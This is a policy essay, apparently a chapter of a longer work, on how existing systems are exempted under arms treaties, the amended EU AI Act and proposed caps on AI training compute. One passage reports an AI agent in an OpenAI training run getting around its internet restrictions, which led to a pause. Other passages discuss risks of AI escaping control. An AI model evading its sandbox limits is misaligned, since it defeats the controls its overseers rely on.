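Chemical weapons were less useful to the major powers than nuclear weapons, which limits what a comparison of the treaties can show about treaty design. Wind can carry gas back towards the army that releases it, and trained soldiers can protect themselves with masks and suits. A US government editorial published by VOA calls the American stockpile "obsolete" and says that destroying it took more than thirty years, so the work must have begun before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. In 1985, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the stockpile. The treaty therefore made permanent a decision the United States had largely taken already.

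Nuclear weapons have not lost their value the way chemical weapons have. SIPRI reports that influential politicians, including some national leaders, now recommend them as a guarantee against attack. Cheating on a nuclear ban would also be more dangerous. The single bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 people, far more than the Ghouta attack, the deadliest chemical attack of the Syrian war. If every country agreed to disarm, one that secretly kept ten nuclear warheads could threaten all the others, so nuclear-armed countries would want far better inspections before destroying their own.

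The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, is a fairly direct test of whether a stricter treaty could overcome this. It applies the approach of the Chemical Weapons Convention to nuclear weapons. It bans them for every member, and a nuclear state that joins must destroy its arsenal on an agreed schedule. In 2022 the members chose a limit of ten years with a possible extension of up to five, the same periods as in the chemical convention. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

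Military value is therefore probably the main reason that owners of chemical weapons agreed to disarm and owners of nuclear weapons did not. It explains less about the terms of the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted numerical limits on some of their nuclear weapons from 1972, two years after the treaty took effect. A treaty could have recognised five nuclear states and later capped their arsenals, or made their status depend on a periodic vote, without requiring any of them to give up its last warhead.

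## Exemptions for existing systems in the EU AI Act

Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on the sale and use of AI, gives the providers of some existing systems a deadline to comply, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did for owners of chemical weapons. It also exempts most existing high-risk systems used outside government for as long as nobody significantly changes their design. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for five states, this one has no end date.

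### What the 2026 law changed

A system is high-risk under the Act if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, or if it serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Its provider, usually the company that develops and sells it, must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and allow for human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. Organisations that use the system have lighter duties.

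These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, warned in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that bundling the delay with other amendments was risky, because the original rules would take effect if negotiations overran. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the start to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products.

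The amending law also rewrote the high-risk part of Article 111 and added a short delay for systems that generate content. The table shows the resulting exemptions. "On the market" includes systems that an organisation has put into service for its own use.

| Existing system | On the market before | Exempt until | What ends the exemption sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Nothing in Article 111 |
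| Generative systems (marking of output only) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | Nothing in Article 111 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses | December 2, 2027 | No end date | A significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in products | August 2, 2028 | No end date | A significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | August 2, 2030 | A significant change in design |
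| Parts of large EU databases, such as those for visas and borders | August 2, 2027 | December 31, 2030 | Nothing in Article 111 |

The amended text sets August 2, 2030 as the deadline for public authorities. Some accounts, including *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), give it as December 31, 2030. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) makes clear that the later date applies to the large EU databases, which a separate paragraph covers. The deadline for public authorities did not move when the rules were postponed, so their grace period for the listed uses shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

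General-purpose models are the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Their providers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce wider risks. The exemption lets a company that released a model before August 2025 keep offering it until August 2027 without meeting these duties. It does not cover models released later, and developers replace their models so often that it will probably lose most of its usefulness before it expires.

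Providers of generative systems get even narrower relief, with four more months to add machine-readable marks that identify images, audio, video and text as AI-generated. According to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the delay does not extend to the Act's other transparency duties, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes.

The Act bans the practices the EU considers most harmful, with no exemption for existing systems. From December 2, 2026, the bans will also cover AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

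### Two hiring tools, two months apart

Suppose that in November 2027, Company A makes its first European sale of a tool that ranks job applicants. Company B starts selling a nearly identical tool in January 2028. Hiring is a listed use, so the cut-off is December 2, 2027, which falls between the two sales.

| Event | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | No high-risk requirements | Must meet all of them before selling |
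| Sells 1,000 more copies of the same tool in 2029 | Still exempt | Already compliant |
| Makes a significant change in design in 2029 | Must comply fully, including a conformity assessment | Needs a new assessment unless the first one provided for the change |
| Supplies the tool to public authorities | Must comply by August 2, 2030 | Already compliant |

Company A's customers benefit too, because the exemption covers everyone who operates the system. An employer that buys the tool in 2029 doesn't take on the duties the Act imposes on users of high-risk systems. EU data protection and discrimination laws still apply to both tools, so a rejected applicant has some protection. But Company A doesn't have to document how its tool works, which may make discrimination harder to prove.

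The exemption also gives Company A a reason not to improve its tool. Suppose full compliance would cost €300,000 and a better ranking method would bring in an extra €200,000. Company A would lose money by releasing the improvement, so it waits. Company B has already paid for compliance and might need only €50,000 for a new assessment, so it would release the same improvement. Company A will update its tool if it can combine several improvements worth more than €300,000. Until then, applicants are judged by the older version. Utilities with exempt coal plants faced the same choice when improving a plant could end its exemption.

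The public-sector deadline could also affect some private users. If Company A markets one version of its tool to both ministries and supermarkets, it will probably upgrade that version for everyone by August 2030. It could instead sell separate versions and leave the private one unchanged, but a disclaimer in the terms of service might not be enough to keep the private version exempt. Under the Act, a system's intended use also depends on its sales material and technical documentation. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer does not count in deciding whether a system is high-risk if the rest of the marketing contradicts it.

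### One sale covers the whole product

The exemption covers the copies Company A sells after the cut-off as well as those it sold before. According to the amending law's preamble, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off may go on selling others of the same "type and model" without additional certification.

Each coal boiler exemption covered one machine, and a utility that wanted another after the cut-off had to meet the new standard. Company A, by contrast, can supply its exempt system to any number of new customers. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the number of exempt copies could keep growing for years after the rules begin.

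Judges use the preamble to interpret the articles, but it cannot override them, and Article 111 itself refers only to "systems". A court could in principle read Article 111 more narrowly, but that looks unlikely because legislators added the explanation in the preamble specifically to settle the matter.

The idea of a unit is harder to apply to online software. Many hiring tools run on the vendor's servers, where one update changes the product for every customer. If the vendor alters the tool each month, the version a customer signs up for in 2029 may have little in common with the one that qualified for the exemption in 2027. How long the exemption lasts will therefore depend mostly on which updates count as significant.

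### Which updates end the exemption

The 2024 Act does not define a significant change in design, but its preamble equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which the Act does define. A change qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

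This definition fits Company B but not Company A, whose exempt tool never had an initial assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) identifies the same problem for general-purpose systems, which also lack an assessed baseline. A strict regulator could argue that because Company A planned for no changes, any update that bears on the requirements is a substantial modification. Company A would reply that an update cannot affect compliance with requirements the tool never had to meet. Until the Commission or a court decides, cautious vendors will avoid major changes, while others will make them and classify them as maintenance.

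CERRE, a Brussels research centre, describes a retailer that buys a tool to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. By making them, the retailer may also become the system's new provider and take on a provider's duties.

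Smaller changes are harder to judge:

- The retailer extends the tool to all its job openings.
- It retrains the tool on the past twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well the tool works for different groups of people.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

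CERRE does not give a firm answer for any of these, though the last seems most likely to count. If it does, many exemptions could be short. A vendor that rents a model from a large AI developer has to switch when the developer withdraws it. A credit-scoring system built on a simple statistical model that the bank owns has no such dependence and could run for a decade. The indefinite exemption therefore probably benefits providers of older, simpler systems more than those whose products rely on the latest models.

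A system can also become riskier without being modified. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to alert staff if patients deteriorate afterwards. The alert system uses the risk rating to set its alarm threshold, so it may perform worse after the rating system's vendor recalibrates that system. An exempt alert system would still stay exempt, because its own design had not changed.

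The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Companies that want to update their products freely have an interest in a narrow definition. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series that includes its study. A narrow definition would reduce paperwork for compliant products, but it would also let exempt products change a great deal without ever being assessed.

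### The charge that the delay rewards a rush

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called Article 111 "a loophole" in an interview with Soares in April 2026, while the postponement was under negotiation. He argued that companies would have an incentive to launch products before the rules began, especially the riskiest products, because those carried the most obligations. In Caroli's example, hiring software sold before December 2, 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely unless its provider substantially altered it.

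Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made the same prediction and thought some companies would rush products to market to avoid compliance costs. His organisation and LobbyControl, a similar German group, also reported that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations, though these figures measure only access to officials, not what each group obtained.

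The 2024 Act already exempted existing high-risk systems without an end date. The Omnibus gave companies longer to use this loophole by postponing the cut-off for the listed uses sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027.

For products, the cut-off date for the exemption moved by two years, although the rules themselves were postponed by only one. The 2024 text had set the cut-off at August 2, 2026 for every high-risk system, even though the rules for products would begin a year later. The provider of an AI medical device first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply from August 2027. The amended text exempts everything sold before the rules begin, so the same device now qualifies for an indefinite exemption.

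This earlier arrangement separated the delay from the exemption. Legislators could have done the same for hiring tools by postponing the rules to December 2027 and leaving the cut-off at August 2026. Vendors would have had the same extra time to prepare, but launching a system shortly before the rules took effect would not have exempted it permanently.

### The case for the delay and the exemption

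The amending law justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The Act's requirements are broad, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into detailed specifications. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. Without these standards, the lawyer Andreas Splittgerber told TechTarget in *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), companies have a law that defines outcomes but no clear list of what to do.

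Caroli accepts that standards help but points out that they are voluntary, since a company can show compliance in other ways. She thinks the member states' failure to set up their enforcement authorities was the bigger problem, because the Act cannot work without those authorities. She also sees a flaw in the Commission's original proposal, which would have let the rules start early once standards were ready and so given companies a reason to delay the standards. Parliament and the member states removed that incentive by choosing fixed dates.

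Missing standards are a good reason to give every company more time, but they do little to justify a permanent exemption for existing systems. Once the standards exist, a company with an existing system can use them as easily as a company with a new one. Changing a finished product may cost more than designing a new one to comply, which would justify a longer deadline for existing systems. The EU set such a deadline for those used by public authorities. A town hall's existing hiring tool must comply by August 2030, while a supermarket may keep using the same type of tool indefinitely without complying.

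A better defence of the exemptions is that they follow EU product law, where new safety rules normally apply to goods sold after a certain date and owners may keep using what they already have. Recalling every older product would be expensive, and companies could not plan if each new rule applied to past sales. Caroli herself described the grace period for marking AI-generated content as one of the least controversial parts of the Omnibus, because it followed the approach the Act already took elsewhere.

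The exemption for high-risk systems is more generous than is usual in EU product law. EU product rules usually treat each unit separately, so a washing machine sold after a cut-off must meet the new standard even if the manufacturer has sold the same model for years. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation let companies keep selling some older types of device if they made no significant changes to the design or intended purpose. However, those devices had passed an assessment under the previous law, and their exemption ends in 2027 or 2028, depending on the type. The EU had to extend the deadlines for devices in 2023, so an end date would not have guaranteed that exempt AI systems complied on time, but it would at least have required someone to ask for an extension.

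The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus from the opposite direction. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), she argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay postponed this problem without solving it. The planned standards are meant to cover fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and she expects a standard that works in one to be close to meaningless in another. Few outside bodies are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. A company that could not comply in 2026 because there was no standard may still not have one in 2027.

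The shortage of assessors is a stronger argument for delaying the rules on medical devices than for delaying those on hiring tools, because companies that sell hiring software assess their own products. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require an outside assessor.

If Raposo is right about the burden, the exemption protects incumbents more than its critics suggest, because exempt companies benefit when newcomers face strict rules. Raposo notes that uncertain rules already favour companies with enough money and lawyers to cope with them. Simplifying the requirements would reduce Company B's costs and make Company A's exemption less valuable, whereas postponing them would not narrow the gap between the two companies.

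### Evidence of a rush so far

No published data show that companies are rushing high-risk systems to market to qualify for the exemption. Lagodinsky and Vranken described an incentive to do so but gave no cases or figures. The first cut-off is more than a year away, and American truck makers increased production mainly in the last six months before a new engine standard, so a rush among AI companies might not appear until the second half of 2027.

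Even then, a rush to beat the deadline could be hard to detect. An AI company needs only one genuine sale before the deadline to exempt a whole product line, whereas each exempt truck had to be built before its deadline. Competition also gives AI companies other reasons to launch quickly, so a large number of launches in autumn 2027 would be weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence would be a cluster of first sales just before December 2, followed by a drop, with no similar pattern among AI products that the high-risk rules do not cover.

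Regulators may lack the records for that comparison. Providers must register high-risk systems for most of the listed uses in a public EU database, but exempt providers do not have to. The authorities will know least about the products they exempted, as with the American chemicals that escaped testing. They could ask companies to report the date of the first sale and a short description of the design at that time. Without this record, they would struggle to tell whether a tool on sale in 2030 is the same one that qualified in 2027.

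## Proposed limits on AI training compute

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by how people use them. Several proposed international agreements would instead limit how large a model anyone may train. They measure size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies or a ban begins. No country has signed such an agreement. Governments that did would have to decide how to treat existing models, much as the EU did in Article 111, because many of these models are already larger than the lowest proposed cap.

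### Four proposed caps

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI, four of which set a cap on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest, $10^{24}$ FLOP. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that fears AI much smarter than humans could escape control and cause human extinction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the cap at $10^{25}$ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set it at $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousand times the lowest.

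Suppose a company has already trained a model with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP when one of these caps takes effect.

| Cap on new training (FLOP) | Approval or licence needed above (FLOP) | Existing model compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | $10^{22}$ | 500 times as large |
| $10^{25}$ | None specified | 50 times as large |
| $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | Half as large |

Under the lowest cap, the existing model used 500 times the compute a newcomer could use. Under the highest, a newcomer could use twice as much compute as the incumbent did, so no model would need grandfathering until somebody exceeded the cap. The lower caps would also affect much older models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*), which is twenty times the lowest cap.

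An exemption is worth more if the owner can keep improving the exempt model, as utilities did with old boilers. Scher and colleagues would forbid further training runs of more than $10^{23}$ FLOP on models that predate the treaty. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable. Koopmanschap and Barten list no rule on this for the other two proposals, so owners might be able to argue that further training of an old model falls outside the cap.

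Miotti and Aguirre also propose limiting how fast a group of chips may compute, to $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations a second respectively. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs about $10^{15}$, so the limits correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Some data centres are larger than that, so a speed limit would restrict existing hardware even where the training cap did not affect existing models. Miotti's speed limit would also take effect before his training cap, since hardware running at that limit would need over three years to reach $10^{27}$ operations.

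### What the strictest proposal exempts

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans new training above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. A technical body could also allow larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars.

The proposed cap exempts existing models, however large they are, so they can stay in use. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them, so governments could not stop people from running them. The exemption exists partly for this reason and partly to keep the benefits of current AI.

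Some of the treaties that the draft cites as precedents were stricter about existing weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Deleting a model is harder to verify than scrapping a ship, because nobody can yet check that a developer has deleted every copy.

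The limit on further training is tight. For a model that used $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, another $10^{23}$ adds only 0.02%. As worded, the limit applies to each run rather than the total, so an owner could try many runs in succession. But inspectors would have to approve every run above $10^{22}$ FLOP and could refuse.

Owners would also keep their chips, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could buy chips from owners who prefer to sell, or offer cheap electricity to those who cooperate.

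An appendix to the draft gives a timetable for registering these clusters, starting with the largest. It also shows how long a cluster of each size would take to train a model at the $10^{24}$ cap.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

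Each deadline allows about as much time as a cluster of that size would need to finish a training run at the cap if it started on the first day. Owners of smaller clusters therefore get longer to comply but gain little opportunity to break the rule. The main text of the draft allows only 120 days for every covered cluster, so the two timetables conflict for the smallest ones.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that keeps its AI chips could expel the inspectors and resume training almost immediately, whereas rebuilding destroyed chips and chip factories might take a decade or more. At the speeds in the table, 100,000 H100s could repeat the $5 \times 10^{26}$ run in 58 days. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because the chips are useful for running existing models, and rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter governments.

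### How long the leaders' advantage would last

A cap on compute does not by itself freeze AI capabilities, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a newcomer has $G$ times less compute than an incumbent used, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $k$ every year, the newcomer catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln k}$$

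years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of $k$ that range from 3 to 60. The table adds 6 as an intermediate value.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Hundredfold gap closes in | 500-fold gap closes in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

These figures assume that newcomers learn of each improvement immediately, that improvements help small training runs as much as large ones, and that the exempt model itself does not improve. Most importantly, they assume no effective limit on research. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and allow only approved techniques in training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP.

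If that ban worked perfectly, the owners of exempt models would keep their advantage for as long as the treaty lasted. If it failed, newcomers would catch up within a few years, but the cap would no longer prevent anyone from building models as capable as the largest exempt ones. It would therefore be hard to make the treaty work without preserving the leaders' advantage. Regulators could lower the cap as efficiency improved, but this would keep newcomers behind. If efficiency tripled every year, a cap of $10^{24}$ would have to fall to about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ within four years to hold capabilities steady.

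Models with published weights reduce newcomers' disadvantage. A newcomer could download gpt-oss-120B, which was trained with about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and build a business on it without training anything. The incumbent's lead in training compute would then be 100-fold instead of 500-fold. The cap would mainly hinder companies that want to train their own large models.

### Are existing models safe enough to exempt?

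The exemption would let people keep running existing systems on the premise that these "are not catastrophically dangerous", in Barnett's words. By his definition, a model is catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, if it could substantially help to develop a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either.

The premise was easier to defend when Scher and colleagues published their draft in 2025. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated its new model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capabilities, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Critical is above High in the company's safety framework, and no earlier OpenAI model had reached it. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company planned to give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. The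 public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product and concerns one kind of harm, so it does not prove that Astra is catastrophically dangerous in Barnett's sense. But it weakens the case for letting everyone run existing models without supervision, since OpenAI evidently thinks this one needs restrictions on its use. Those restrictions work only while the company controls the weights, so they would not stop someone who had stolen a copy.

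Later that month, OpenAI went further after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. It paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model. A treaty that froze training but exempted all inference would have allowed the inference with tool use that OpenAI paused.

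A treaty negotiated now could still exempt older models outright and attach conditions to models like Astra. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training, which is one reason they want a cap before such models exist. Whether an unconditional exemption is acceptable therefore depends on its cut-off date. An exemption covering only models from 2025 would have been safer than one that also covers models from late 2026.

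### Why a trained model is hard to contain

Barnett argues that preventing dangerous training is much easier than containing a dangerous model afterwards. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. To stop training, regulators need to watch a limited number of very large sites, but they would need to find far smaller ones to stop people from using the finished model.

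Koopmanschap and Barten show how hard it is to locate AI chips. Satellites can usually spot a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, but one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and looks unremarkable from outside. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million AI chips could remain unaccounted for after investigators had traced the rest to their owners. That would be enough for ten training clusters of 100,000 chips each, or 125,000 clusters of eight for running models.

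The 16-chip limit in the draft treaty would not solve this problem. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and the weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000. An owner could therefore run one of these models on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor.

Even if a developer deleted a model, rival governments could not be sure that it had not kept a copy. Developers copy a model across many chips during training and save intermediate versions. By contrast, when Russia and the United States destroyed their chemical weapons, inspectors watched and measured what remained. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

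His main argument against waiting is that a developer could train a dangerous model before governments impose a cap, and they may be unable to undo the result. Governments also might not know which training run to stop, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Delay also lets chips spread to more owners and gives governments time to build secret data centres.

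The argument is strong on the consequences of a mistake, but it cannot establish that the next generation of models will be dangerous enough for them to matter. A government that doubts this would also weigh the medical, scientific and economic benefits lost to an early cap. Barnett himself recommends that governments track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and develop ways to monitor data centres, rather than impose a cap immediately. These steps cost relatively little and would make a later cap possible, so they are worth taking even for an undecided government.

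### The case for building up in stages

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can securely report their own use. Until then, verifying compliance would require inspectors to have continuous physical access to data centres, or owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. That is feasible for a few large sites but harder for thousands of small ones.

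Current AI is also valuable to the people who use it. Barnett expects opposition to restraint to grow as the economy, armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI. Letting existing models run means that users lose less under a cap, which makes it easier to accept. But this dependence grows every year, which is also a reason to act early.

The greatest obstacle is consent. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. An American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They therefore describe a possible path in six stages, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend as such:

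1. The two governments make a joint declaration, promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on high-risk systems each year, and notify each other of major training runs.
3. They negotiate a ban and test ways of verifying it.
4. The treaty takes effect, with its cap on training.
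5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world uses their solutions to develop it safely.

Arms control has often advanced in stages. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The drawback of the staged approach here is that the cap arrives only at the fourth stage, so during the first three, developers could still train models that the treaty would later exempt. The timetable for registering chips is different because it runs after the ban on training has begun.

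### Training before the cut-off

If the treaty exempts every model that exists when it takes effect, developers who expect the exemption have a reason to train the largest models they can beforehand. Fishers have a similar incentive to catch more when their quotas will depend on past catch, but a developer needs only one finished model, which it can copy without limit. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the compute used for leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. At the lower rate, three years of negotiation would increase the largest model's compute from 500 to 32,000 times the cap. If efficiency tripled every year, newcomers would then need 9.4 years to catch up instead of 5.7.

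Developers already compete to train larger models, so the treaty might not speed them up much, but it would still weaken any reason to slow down during the talks. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to rush by exempting only models finished before a date already past, as the NPT did with nuclear tests. The training notices in the second stage would help establish which models qualified. Governments could then stop companies from selling models finished after that date, but might not be able to stop people from running copies that had already spread.

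States could also prepare by stockpiling chips, which Barnett lists among the ways governments might lose the ability to enforce a cap. Belfield thinks advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones obsolete within years or even months. That is true for a company trying to keep up with the frontier, but under a fixed cap, old chips could still train a forbidden model. A thousand hidden H100s could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in under twelve days, so Barnett's concern is more serious for this kind of treaty.

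### AI agreements on the nuclear model

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, that would control access to chips instead of capping training. Countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would sell large quantities only to states that regulate powerful AI and accept international oversight. The agreement would take effect in four phases: a chip registry, audits of suppliers, security features on the chips, and finally the denial of chips to states outside the system.

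Belfield acknowledges that critics could say the plan, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), divides states unfairly. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but had no effective regime for regulating advanced AI when he wrote, might resent losing access. But a state could gain access by meeting the safeguards, whereas no country can become a sixth recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Much would depend on who judged compliance, since the main suppliers are the United States and its allies. Belfield thinks the accompanying oversight agency would probably begin without China.

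The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would cap the United States and China as well as everyone else, so neither could enlarge its models as the five nuclear powers can enlarge their arsenals. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks. The treaty is more generous to the two countries in its governance, because they would initially be the only members of the council that runs it. Either could block a change to the cap, and amendments they both accepted would take effect for every country in the treaty. The council could admit other members but would not have to.

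Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting where power and chips are concentrated, and think a small council could respond faster to technical change. It is also the part of the treaty most likely to entrench the leading countries, because their vetoes have no end date, whereas their exempt models could become outdated if research continued.

### When to relax a cap

Finke studies how a compute cap could end, which most proposals do not address. He distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap by a step, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. He argues that a good condition should track the actual risk, be easy to verify, leave states some control over their own affairs, and have worked in earlier treaties. He ranks tracking the risk first.

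A fixed date for lifting the cap would be easy to verify but would not show whether AI had become safer. A count of AI accidents could mislead, because a state that wanted to keep the cap might cause accidents deliberately, and older models might behave safely even if larger ones would not. An expert council could weigh the risk more fully, but governments might reject its conclusions. Finke also considers technical tests, such as whether hired attackers can make a capable model produce harmful output. He considers none of these conditions sufficient alone.

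His solution is to limit the agreement to five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them in that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

| | Draft treaty | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
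| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Who decides to relax the cap | The council, initially the United States and China | The members, on a proposal from a new organisation |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
| Condition for leaving | Give up or disable all large chip clusters | Extraordinary events |

Finke and Scher and colleagues disagree about withdrawal because they fear different things. Finke worries that a state outside the agreement might rapidly build a large data centre, which has taken as little as four months, and that members would want to be free to respond. Without such a rival, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues fear that one departure would start a race, so their proposal discourages withdrawal.

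Finke's five-year term would force incumbents to defend the cap in public, but five years is a long time in a field that moves this fast. With no limit on research and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a developer could get as much from $10^{24}$ FLOP by the end of the term as from $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ at the start, so the cap would in effect loosen 243-fold without a vote. Developers who expected it to expire could also spend the last years building data centres, which would favour those with the most money. Finke also warns that some actors might try to preserve a cap after AI had become safe, and owners of large exempt models would have an obvious reason to do so.

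### The 2026 calls to pace development

At the 2026 World Economic Forum, Finke reports, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

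Stavins's warning about incumbents who support strict rules for newcomers applies to these calls. If the leading companies slowed new training together while they continued to sell their existing models, they would face less competition during the pause. This is a reason to ask what any agreed pace would allow a newcomer to do. The companies' concern may still be sincere, and evaluators on their premises would be a real constraint.

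Governments have so far agreed to less. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, along with a continuing dialogue whose next exchange is due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel resembles part of the second stage in Scher and colleagues' hypothetical path, although the two countries have not agreed to report their training runs to each other.

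None of these measures, as reported, limits training compute or sets a cut-off date for existing models. The most concrete restriction was OpenAI's September pause, and the company said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. By Finke's criteria, this is a weak condition for relaxing a restriction, because outsiders cannot easily verify it and OpenAI, which gains from resuming, decides when to do so.

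## Choosing between a gradual phase-out and an immediate ban

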